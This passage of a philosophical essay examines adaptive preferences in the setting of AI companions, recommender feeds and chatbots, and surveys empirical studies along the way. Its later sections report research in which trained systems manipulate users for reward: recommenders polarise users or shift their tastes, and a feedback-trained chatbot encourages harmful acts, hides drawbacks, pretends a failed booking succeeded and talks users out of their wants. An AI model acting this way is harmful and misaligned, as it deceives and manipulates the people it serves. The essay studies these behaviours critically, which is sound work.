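Antifrustrationism has a more serious problem with the cases that the concept of adaptive preferences was meant to explain. On Fehige's view, once the fox stops wanting the grapes, he is as well off in this respect as if he had eaten them. The resigned worker's loss of interest in schooling also counts as an improvement. So antifrustrationism works for wants that someone creates but gives badly wrong results for wants that someone loses, and the companion user has gained some wants and lost others.

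Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and then makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. This includes facts that have no bearing on their life, such as the day of the week on which the last dinosaur died. The deletion resembles what happened to the fox, while the new preferences are more like the one Parfit's drug creates. A summative theory implies that everyone should use the machine, which Zinke finds hard to accept. On Fehige's view, the new preferences would not make the person better off, but the deletions still would.

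Zinke considers the principle that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This would rule out the machine but permit Ann's parents to interest her in painting. It would also allow an AI companion to weaken the desire for friends in someone who had tried for years to make them and failed, but not in someone whose friends still called. She doubts that anyone who cares only about preference satisfaction can justify the principle, because the natural reasons for it seem to be about autonomy.

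*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* tries to avoid relying on autonomy by defending views that favour satisfying people's existing preferences but are neutral about creating new ones and satisfying those. On these views, the pill would frustrate the existing attachments of the man who loves Sam, and the pleasures of reading about science can't make up for this because the pill creates his desire for them. Similarly, an AI companion can't compensate for a user's lost friendships by creating a stronger desire for itself.

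This seems to be the best of these accounts for the companion user, because it counts what the user wanted before. But on the version that counts only current preferences, the result depends on when we ask, because a preference for friends stops counting once the user no longer has it. Terlazzo found the same divide between before and after. The view also implies that if the programme gave the women in Andhra Pradesh a new want for clean water, satisfying it would be no gain in itself. To avoid this, a defender would need Baber to be right that the women had preferred clean water all along.

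### When a measure replaces a value

Theories of satisfied and frustrated desires tend to miss what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture". This happens when a person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions based on that version instead. Nguyen's examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on social media and students' grade averages. Someone might buy a tracker to get healthier and, a few months later, be pacing round the kitchen at midnight to reach ten thousand steps.

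This can happen even when nothing is out of reach. The person still cares about health in some sense, but has let someone else's measure stand in for it. Nguyen objects that they then stop adjusting their values in response to their own experience. For example, a person who notices that they feel better after swimming will not swim more if the tracker only counts steps.

Value capture doesn't fit the feed viewer as first described, who likes the videos and isn't pursuing a score. It would better fit a viewer who began posting videos to make friends laugh and now deletes any that don't get enough likes, including ones the friends enjoyed. Value capture describes this change better than Elster's account or the dependence effect does. The viewer has wanted an audience all along, but now wants one measured in likes.

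Value capture fits the case of the persuaded voter only if the chatbot supplies a measure. For example, the chatbot might tell the voter that a party matches 87% of their views, and the voter might then follow that score and stop asking which views matter most. A voter who accepted a good argument hasn't had their values captured, even if the argument was new to them. It would also be unhelpful to say that the voter who followed the score was manipulated if the chatbot calculated it honestly.

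Whether Nguyen's idea applies to the companion user depends on what replaced friendship. An app that displayed a daily streak could lead a user to value the streak more than the conversation. A user might also come to treat constant agreement as a substitute for being understood. Nguyen's idea could plausibly extend to this case, because agreement, though not a number, is a simplified version of something the user valued. The idea would then explain what the companionship lacks without assuming that friends were unavailable.

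Value capture may describe the company's staff better than its users. The staff might have started out wanting to help people enjoy their evenings, then adopted viewing time as a measure because it was easy to collect. If they now judge every change to the product by viewing time, they have replaced one of their own values with a number, which will shape the product.

Adopting a simple measure is sometimes reasonable. A beginner who doesn't know how far to run may do well to follow a training app until they know what suits them, and someone recovering from an illness may need a step count to get out of the house. The concept also doesn't cover new wants that come with no measure attached, probably including those of most people who just like watching short videos.

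## Whether something must be out of reach

The strict reading of adaptive preference requires that something be out of reach, while value capture and Parfit's drug do not. The strict reading excludes the companion user because the example stipulates that human friends are still available. A real user may have had no friends to begin with, and would then meet the requirement, because an app that will talk all night does not put human company within reach.

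### When a companion replaces missing company

Muldoon and Parke attribute the popularity of AI companions to a shortage of care and human contact. They argue that public investment in mental health services, community facilities and welfare is declining worldwide, and that companies have moved into the resulting "care vacuum". They also point to the Covid pandemic, when distancing rules kept people apart and demand for companions surged. Their article is theoretical, however, and a surge in demand does not show whether the new users valued human company any less.

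Consider again the user who tried for years to make friends, failed, and decided that human company was overrated. Suppose this user talks to an AI companion every evening. The change of mind still looks like sour grapes, but if the companion already eases the loneliness, devaluing human company would relieve less pain. A good substitute might therefore protect the user's wish for friends, much as someone who can tolerate instant coffee has no need to decide that they never liked fresh coffee.

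A lot then depends on how well companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, describes one study in which a companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as well as a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a companion helped less than with a randomly chosen fellow participant, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person. If the relief is only partial, some frustration remains and the sour-grapes mechanism can still operate. The newcomer may also have soured on friendship before installing the app, in which case the companion could not have caused or prevented the change.

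Muldoon and Parke think companies have a reason to relieve loneliness only partly, because a company that sells comfort to lonely people can earn more if they stay lonely. Whether the newcomer is worse off for using the app depends on the alternative. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares users with how they would have fared without the companion and with a more responsibly designed one. The newcomer could be better off than with no app but worse off than with one that kept suggesting the local choir. The strict reading requires neither comparison, because the lack of friends would make the newcomer's low opinion of friendship adaptive, whoever was to blame for that lack.

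### What trials of chatbots have measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers gave some participants personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

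The same uncertainty affects longer-term evidence about companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Because chatbot use and these outcomes were measured in the same follow-up survey, the result doesn't show which came first. The companions may have crowded out human company, or people who were short of company may have turned to companions. Only in the second case was a good already missing, as the strict reading requires.

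In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs that ordinary AI assistants crowd out contact with other people. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. The effect is small, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. But these participants plainly had people they could turn to, and did so when they gave up the assistant.

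None of these results shows how much people still wanted human company. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using data from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose an AI. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, while the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Among people randomly assigned personal topics, the share choosing a human fell by about ten percentage points, compared with under two among those assigned impersonal ones, so the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. However, the answers are self-reported and cover only one use of human company, and someone could prefer to discuss a divorce with a chatbot but still want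 to spend as much time with friends as before.

People can also become less satisfied with company that they still have. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, which compared a chatbot that agreed with users about their personal problems with one that stayed neutral. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to account for part of the difference. This looks like a raised standard rather than sour grapes. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study, a woman similarly reported that conversations with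 her boyfriend appealed to her less once she had an AI companion to talk to, although he was still available to her.

In these studies, the people closest to the fox's position took part in two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random, so some people asked for a human and got an AI. After five minutes, they were more likely to choose an AI for next time than people who had asked for a human and got one. But they also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so they may simply have learnt something about AI. People who asked for a human and got one found that person less supportive than they had expected, which could account for some of the gap. Shi and colleagues compare ratings before and after only for the partner each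 person got, so it is unclear whether anyone came to think worse of the human they had asked for but didn't get.

A better test would recruit people who want friends and can't find any, give half of them an AI companion, and track what all of them think of friendship. If companions protect the wish for friends by easing the pain of not having them, opinions of friendship should fall faster in the group without companions.

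### Options that never appear

Someone who scrolls past a documentary to watch a comedy has turned the documentary down. If the feed never showed the documentary, the person has expressed no opinion of it, but the viewing record looks the same in both cases.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, offer a simple model of how this happens on Netflix. Each viewer has a favourite among a hit, a moderately popular title and an obscure one, and the system recommends one of the three. When it has too little data to identify the viewer's favourite, it falls back on the hit. A recommendation makes a title more attractive at the moment of choice by an amount b:

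V = U + b for the recommended title

V = U for the other titles

U is the value the viewer would get from watching the title, and the viewer picks the title with the highest V unless they would rather watch nothing. As an invented example, suppose the obscure film is worth 6 to a viewer, the hit is worth 5, and b is 2. If the system recommends the hit, its V is 7, and the viewer watches it instead of the film they would have enjoyed more. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that showing a Netflix title to the average user triples the chance that they watch it.

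Better algorithms do not necessarily narrow what people watch. Aridor and colleagues analysed a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every update. The updates moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, barely affected viewing of obscure ones, and increased viewing overall. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* also estimates that simply recommending popular titles would make viewing much less diverse, while random recommendations would make it barely more diverse.

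This is decent evidence against the idea that recommenders push everyone towards the same few things. However, all six researchers worked for Netflix. They also measured how total viewing is spread across titles, and that spread can widen while each person's viewing narrows. If a million people stopped watching the same twenty hits and each settled into a single genre, the total would look more varied.

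Even if a recommender hides good options, the strict reading will usually not apply, because nobody feels frustrated about a film they have never heard of. Such a viewer is closer to the people in Sen's cases who grew up without the missing good. But a system can also stop showing people something they already love. For example, a listener might use a music app to find new folk albums until a redesign stops it from recommending them. She concludes that hardly anyone makes that sort of music now, misses it for a while, then decides that it all sounded the same anyway. Because she stopped wanting the music as a result of believing it was gone, this is sour grapes, even though she could find new albums with a short search. A friend could test the diagnosis by playing her one.

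### Alternatives that no user can get alone

A crowded market can still lack the product a person wants. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation report on 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties. Someone who wants a companion app that keeps their data private therefore has few options, even though many apps are available.

Many people in this position would presumably resign themselves, still minding about their data but no longer trying to protect it. They still want privacy, so their preference has not adapted. The strict reading covers a user who minded at first, saw that nearly every app would take the data anyway, and now says that privacy was never important to them. Both kinds of user click "accept", so a company cannot cite their clicks as evidence that they do not care.

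Sometimes a person could have the alternative only if other people changed too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually value a product by how much money would persuade someone to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, students benefited from both platforms. But a student who leaves alone may lose touch with the people who stay, and the usual measure counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of the platform. Once Bursztyn and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated benefit turned into a loss, and they conclude that active users can prefer a platform not to exist. To use invented figures, a student might demand $30 to leave alone but be willing to pay $10 for everyone to leave together. An earlier draft by Bursztyn and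 colleagues makes the same point about luxury brands, which people may buy because they would lose status without them.

A social life that doesn't run through the app is therefore out of reach for each student, however many videos the app offers. This meets the strict reading's requirement that something be unavailable. But the students who would rather the platform did not exist have not adapted to it, because they still want what they can't get. A student has an adaptive preference if they once wanted a social life outside the app, saw no prospect of it, and now think that evenings without phones would be dull. That student would tell researchers that the platform is a good thing, so a study based on what students say they want would tend to underestimate how many of them the platform had trapped.

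Testing for this would mean offering the alternative to a whole group at once. A boarding school could lock away everyone's phones for a term, then ask the pupils who had expected to hate it what they thought. If they had come to like it, they might have wanted this all along, or they might only have got used to it.

### Adaptation without any lack

Some economists count getting used to something as adaptation. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) defines preferences as adaptive when people value their present situation more highly than they would if they were in a different one. This definition doesn't require anything to be unavailable. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there.

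The formal definition uses ρ(x) for the tastes that a person settles into after having x for long enough. Preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two options x and y:

If y is better than x by the tastes ρ(x), then y is better than x by the tastes ρ(y).

So people who wanted to switch will not want to switch back once they are used to the change. Someone whose tastes never change also meets the definition.

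Von Weizsäcker wants to defend using preferences to judge how well an economy works. If people's tastes depend on what they consume, he says, using those tastes as a standard is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He proposes looking at sequences of improvements, in which a person prefers each new situation to the last by the tastes they have at the time. If such a sequence could lead back to where it started, it would make little sense to call the steps improvements. He proves that, given some other assumptions, adaptive preferences rule out such circles.

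The simplest version of his proof assumes that people get the most out of a situation when their tastes have adjusted to it. If U(x; ρ) is what someone gets out of x with tastes ρ, then:

U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ …

Each move makes the person better off, and getting used to it never makes them worse off, so they cannot end up back at x₀.

The other assumptions matter, as one of von Weizsäcker's examples shows. Its three options could be video apps A, B and C. People who are used to A like B best and C least, those used to B like C best and A least, and those used to C like A best and B least. These tastes fit the definition, yet someone could keep switching from A to B to C and back to A forever, and every switch would count as an improvement. His theorem avoids this cycle by dealing with goods that people can have in continuously varying amounts.

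On this definition, a feed viewer who was drawn to short videos while still reading in the evenings, and now likes them even more, has adaptive preferences, as does someone who has learnt to love opera. A viewer who wanted the videos but, after months of them, would rather have the books back does not, although this is the viewer critics of feeds tend to worry about. The definition also does not imply that adaptive preferences are suspect. Von Weizsäcker thinks adaptation makes a free economy workable, and he praises entrepreneurs who introduce things that most people would have voted against but later approve of. The makers of AI companions could describe themselves the same way.

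His argument relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people would choose a sequence of improvements over staying where they are, even if they knew their tastes would change along the way. This is plausible for rising incomes but much less so for AI companions. A person with close friends might start by using a companion late at night, then skip a tiring party to talk to it, then stop ringing people back. Each step could seem like an improvement at the time, but many people would refuse to take the first one if they could see the whole path in advance.

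Von Weizsäcker is probably right that people tend to grow attached to what they have. He cites research on consumer demand showing that people who have consumed more of something in the past go on to want more of it, which economists call habit formation. A strict reader can accept all of this, because Elster already lists fitting one's wants to one's past behaviour as a separate defect. Von Weizsäcker and Elster use the term "adaptive preferences" for different processes. Showing that a feed viewer's want is adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense doesn't show that it is a case of sour grapes, and gives no reason to discount it.

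### Which AI cases are adaptive on the strict reading

On the strict reading, the newcomer who gave up on friendship has an adaptive preference if they gave up because they failed to find friends. So does a user who gave up on it in the false belief that nobody would put up with them. The folk listener, the student who lost interest in life without TikTok, and the user who stopped minding about privacy also qualify. The original companion user and the ordinary feed viewer still do not, nor do people who still saw their friends but became less satisfied with them because a chatbot agreed more than the friends did.

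Even in the cases that qualify, the adaptive preference may not be the one AI cultivated. The newcomer's loss of interest in friends is adaptive, but the app cultivated a desire for the companion, which the newcomer can easily get. The folk listener is a clearer case of AI producing an adaptive preference, because the recommender gave her the false impression that the music had gone.

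## How an AI system can gain by changing what people want

The fox's frustration ends if someone brings him the grapes or if he stops wanting them. A company that runs a recommender has the same two options when its users want things it doesn't supply. Suppose a video platform has few good documentaries and many prank videos. It could buy more documentaries, or its recommender could turn people who like documentaries into people who like pranks. Their wants would then fit what is available, as the fox's do, but the change would come from software the company trains to raise a score, not from their own minds.

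Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement gives it an incentive to change what people want, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. Only the first reason involves a shortage of content. A recommender could also strengthen a mild taste to get more clicks, even when the platform has plenty of content for every taste.

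### A model in which people's wants change

Engineers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a score for each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to the highest total. The usual mathematics assumes that the person judges those actions by the same standard throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption and let the score depend on the person's state of mind:

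R(s, a, s′; θ)

Here s is the state of the world before the system acts, a is the action, and s′ is the state afterwards. The person's state of mind, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. R is the score a person in that state of mind would give. An action can change θ as well as the world, so the same action may get a different score next time.

Their main example is about a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was originally or returns him to that state. He scores the two actions as follows:

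| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was originally | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because they count clicks as they come in. The first conspiracy video costs 100 points, but by the next step Bob has changed, and every later video earns 100. Over n steps, the totals are:

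Always do nothing: 10n

Always show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

Doing nothing scores 20 over two steps, 30 over three and 100 over ten. The conspiracy theories score 0, 100 and 800 over the same numbers of steps. The system therefore scores higher by influencing Bob once its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up the score, reaches three. By Bob's original standards, however, ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000.

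Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average score per step after the change is higher than any average the system could achieve without it, then causing the change gives the system a higher total score over enough steps. Any loss from changing the person happens only once, so it matters less as the number of steps grows.

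Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but a system that optimizes only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A longer horizon lets the system account for those later losses. According to the same paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

One could object to adding up Bob's scores. The sum treats 100 points from the conspiracy theorist as cancelling 100 from the man he used to be, and it isn't clear that the two are comparable. Someone might also say that if the original Bob hates the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first video so low that the system gains nothing from the plan. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, with no obvious stopping point.

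The aim of satisfying preferences gives very clear guidance in Bob's case. One version of him yields 10 points a step when satisfied and the other yields 100, so anyone trying to maximise the total should turn him into the second. This is much the same result as Parfit's drug. For a defender of the preference-satisfaction view, it is arguably worse than the case in Holton's preface to Elster, where preferences adapt without limit and the aim of satisfying them gives no guidance.

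### Which version of the person to satisfy

The obvious repair is to score everything by the wants a person started with, but this can reward the system for keeping those wants from changing. Bob would stay as he is, because the system would lose 100 points for each conspiracy video, however much he came to like them. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would score best by keeping him one, and it would gain by winning him back if he later began to doubt the theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns its standard from a man who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits after he might have begun to question them.

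Scoring by people's initial wants doesn't always keep them as they were, either. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it when he does. If scored by his initial wants, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate his life −10 at every step.

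They compare eight possible objectives, including this one:

| What counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays over three or more steps |
| The wants the person ends up with | Turning him into one pays even over a single step |
| The wants the person starts with | Bad wants can get locked in, and Derek ends up as an unhappy poet |
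| The wants the person would have had without the system | Derek still ends up as an unhappy poet |
| The wants at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing is often the only permitted choice |
| The wants at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait pays |
| One set of wants that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
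| All the wants the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only permitted choice |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their comparison doesn't rule out a better ninth objective. The strongest reason to doubt that a formula could solve the problem is another example, in which Diana is on the couch, scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once the exercise has energised her, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

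These numbers are the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would object to what happens to Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula based only on the scores and how they change can't treat the two cases differently, so the difference has to come from something else. It could be that exercise is good for people, which is the kind of claim Khader relies on, or it could be how the change came about, as Colburn and Enoch would expect.

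Diana might also have installed the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that these help to distinguish acceptable changes from manipulation. The model cannot directly record such a preference, a limitation its designers acknowledge. Recording it would help in Diana's case, but Zinke's objection would still apply, because a system could change people's views about being influenced before it changed anything else.

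### From an incentive to actual influence

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score, but training may never find that strategy, or may settle on another. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) therefore distinguish between a system that could learn to influence users for gain and one that actually does so. To test for the second, they imagine training the same algorithm again in a world where recommendations don't affect users' later preferences. If the two versions would ever recommend something different in the same situation, the original is exploiting its influence.

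Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that showed each of five users 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other kinds. Based on studies of social media, they built into the simulation the assumption that articles from the opposing side would make users more attached to their own.

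The recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly gave centrist users what they already liked. It behaved the same way with users it had not been trained on.

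A much simpler recommender did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced a strategy that polarised people, even though a safer one would have earned a similar score. But the result also suggests that a company could give up the polarising strategy with little loss in performance, at least in this simulation.

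The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues is closer to the fox's case. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone in roughly the same place. Users whose tastes lay in two other regions chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The researchers assumed that people adapt their preferences to what they expect to get, so at each step the simulated users moved towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already had. A recommender could then lead users to a new taste by controlling what they expected to see.

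The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, one with a long horizon, and a long-horizon one with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They scored each by the tastes users had at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

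| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and did worst by the other two standards. A company that looked only at engagement would see an improvement, even though the value to users, judged by their original tastes, was slightly negative. The penalty reversed this, which isn't surprising, because training with it directly rewarded the system for doing well by those two standards. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, to below even the short-sighted system's level, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

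They also say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that the results might not carry over to real users. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if people adapt in this way, but it doesn't add to the evidence that they do.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and already safety-trained language model, to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

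In one setting, users told the chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give such replies. Even when only 2% of users approved of them, it identified those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect this behavior. The chatbot was exploiting a desire these users already had. Each conversation lasted a single turn, so training could not reward the chatbot for creating a desire that would lead to approval later.

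The researchers came closer to showing a chatbot creating a want when they simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. However, the researchers had made the users have a good experience afterwards and rate the chatbot more highly as a result, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic.

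Another of their settings comes closest to sour grapes. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. At first the chatbot mostly learned to pretend that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove from the training data the conversations it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to earn approval by making users want the trip less, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

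The experiments do not test the prediction that influence becomes more advantageous over longer horizons. Most of the training covered only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. However, the training was unstable, so they suspect their method was too weak to find longer strategies.

None of this work measures human desire, either. In the two recommender simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which tastes changed. In the chatbot experiments, a language model simulated the user, and a simulated traveller's approving reply doesn't show that a real traveller would lose interest in New York. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people, but the models misled them about whether answers were correct, not about what to want. These experiments give good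 evidence that training can lead a system to find and exploit a way of influencing users if one exists, but experiments on people are needed to learn how easily an AI system can change what they want.

### Whether it matters what moves the want

Someone who distrusts adaptive preferences as poor evidence of welfare has little reason to care whether a person's own mind or an AI system changed the desire. Bob's +100 is no better evidence than the fox's contentment, since it shows only that the system found a state of mind in which Bob approves of what it does.

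Whether a person knows about the constraint matters more on the strict reading, since Colburn's definition requires them to have the preference because of what they believe they cannot have. The traveller doesn't know that the booking failed, so their loss of interest in New York is not an adaptive preference in his sense, even though the failed booking led the chatbot to discourage them. The same goes for users whose recommender steers them towards pranks without their noticing a shortage of documentaries. The simulated users who moved towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy are better candidates, since their beliefs about what they could get helped to change what they wanted. But they would still need to have lost a taste because they thought they couldn't satisfy it, not just gained a more convenient one.

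The fox's drive also differs from a trained system because it relieves a frustration he already has. Elster thinks the drive tends to overshoot, but it has nothing left to relieve once the frustration is gone. A system with a long horizon can make people less satisfied for a while if that leads to wants that score better later. Bob's first conspiracy video is an example, as are the right-wing articles that the simulated left-wing users mostly ignored. The system may also keep strengthening a want as long as this raises the score, even if the person lacked nothing to begin with.

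The AI case is easier to deal with in one respect, because a company can change what its system maximises, while nobody can retrain the fox's drive. The company could add a penalty like the one in the 2022 simulation and accept some loss of engagement. It would still have to decide which changes to penalise, and it could not work out from the scores alone that it should protect Bob from the videos but let the trainer get Diana off the couch.

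## Evidence on whether AI systems form new wants

An experiment on real people has to show that something changed and that the change was in what they want. Researchers have become good at showing change but have seldom tried to show that wants changed.

### What would count as a new want

Suppose the feed viewer had no interest in short videos in January but by June watches two hours of them a night. Several things besides a new want could explain this. The viewer may have always wanted to learn Spanish and come to believe that the videos are a good way to do it. Or they may have discovered a taste they already had, like the holidaymaker who took out the kayak in Chapman and Gneezy's example.

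The viewer may also have formed a habit, if past use makes each new session easier to start. Someone who has been to a gym a few times knows where to park and how long it takes to shower, so going takes less effort even if they enjoy it no more than before. Finally, the viewer may always have found such content hard to resist, and the app may only have put it in front of them.

In a clean test, researchers would give a feed to a random half of a group of people who had never used one. After several months, they would take the feed away, wait, and offer everyone the same choice between short videos and other ways to spend an evening. If the former users chose the videos more often, the feed would have had a lasting effect on their choices. Offering the videos in an app new to both groups would help rule out habit as the explanation.

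A group that used the feed only once would also help. According to Chapman and Gneezy, one try is usually enough to discover a taste, while acquiring one takes repeated exposure. They make an exception for activities like skiing, which beginners may find too frightening to know whether they like them. That exception doesn't apply to short videos, which take no training to watch.

It isn't obvious how long the want would have to last. People who give up coffee may lose a real craving within weeks. But a want that disappears as soon as the app does is hard to distinguish from an impulse the app set off. Lasting a long time isn't enough either, since beliefs and habits can also last for years.

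### Feeding impulses that people already had

The main alternative explanation is that feeds exploit wants people already had, including ones they would rather not act on. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had contained salad.

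They turn this into a model of a person with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and whenever an item appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can choose to stop only when an item does not appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may not be able to stop when it wants to.

The model uses four quantities:

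- v is what an average item is worth to the reflective self.
- W is what the same amount of time would be worth away from the app.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self benefits from the first part of a session, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that it gets nothing from the content and loses W on each further item, of which there are p/(1 − p) on average. This gives:

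Expected length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value would be negative, the person does not open the app. As an invented example, let v be 3 and W be 1:

| Content | q | p | Length of session | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
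| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

More interesting content makes sessions longer and better, while more moreish content makes them even longer but almost worthless. With the last version, a session would last 16.5 items and have a value of −1.5, so the person stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why someone's use of a platform can rise steadily until they suddenly quit.

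Nobody in this example acquires a new want. The two selves respond to content in the same way throughout, and only the content changes. An increase in session length from 6 items to 14 therefore would not show that the platform had cultivated a desire or made its users better off.

Unlike the resigned worker, whose adaptive preferences leave him sincerely without complaint, people whose impulses keep them on an app do have a complaint, and many would say so if asked. If most heavy viewers are like these app users, we have much less reason to distrust what they say they want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a similar conflict, in which a product satisfies someone's current desire but frustrates a desire about their desires. Its example is giving a cigarette to a person who wants one but also wants to stop smoking.

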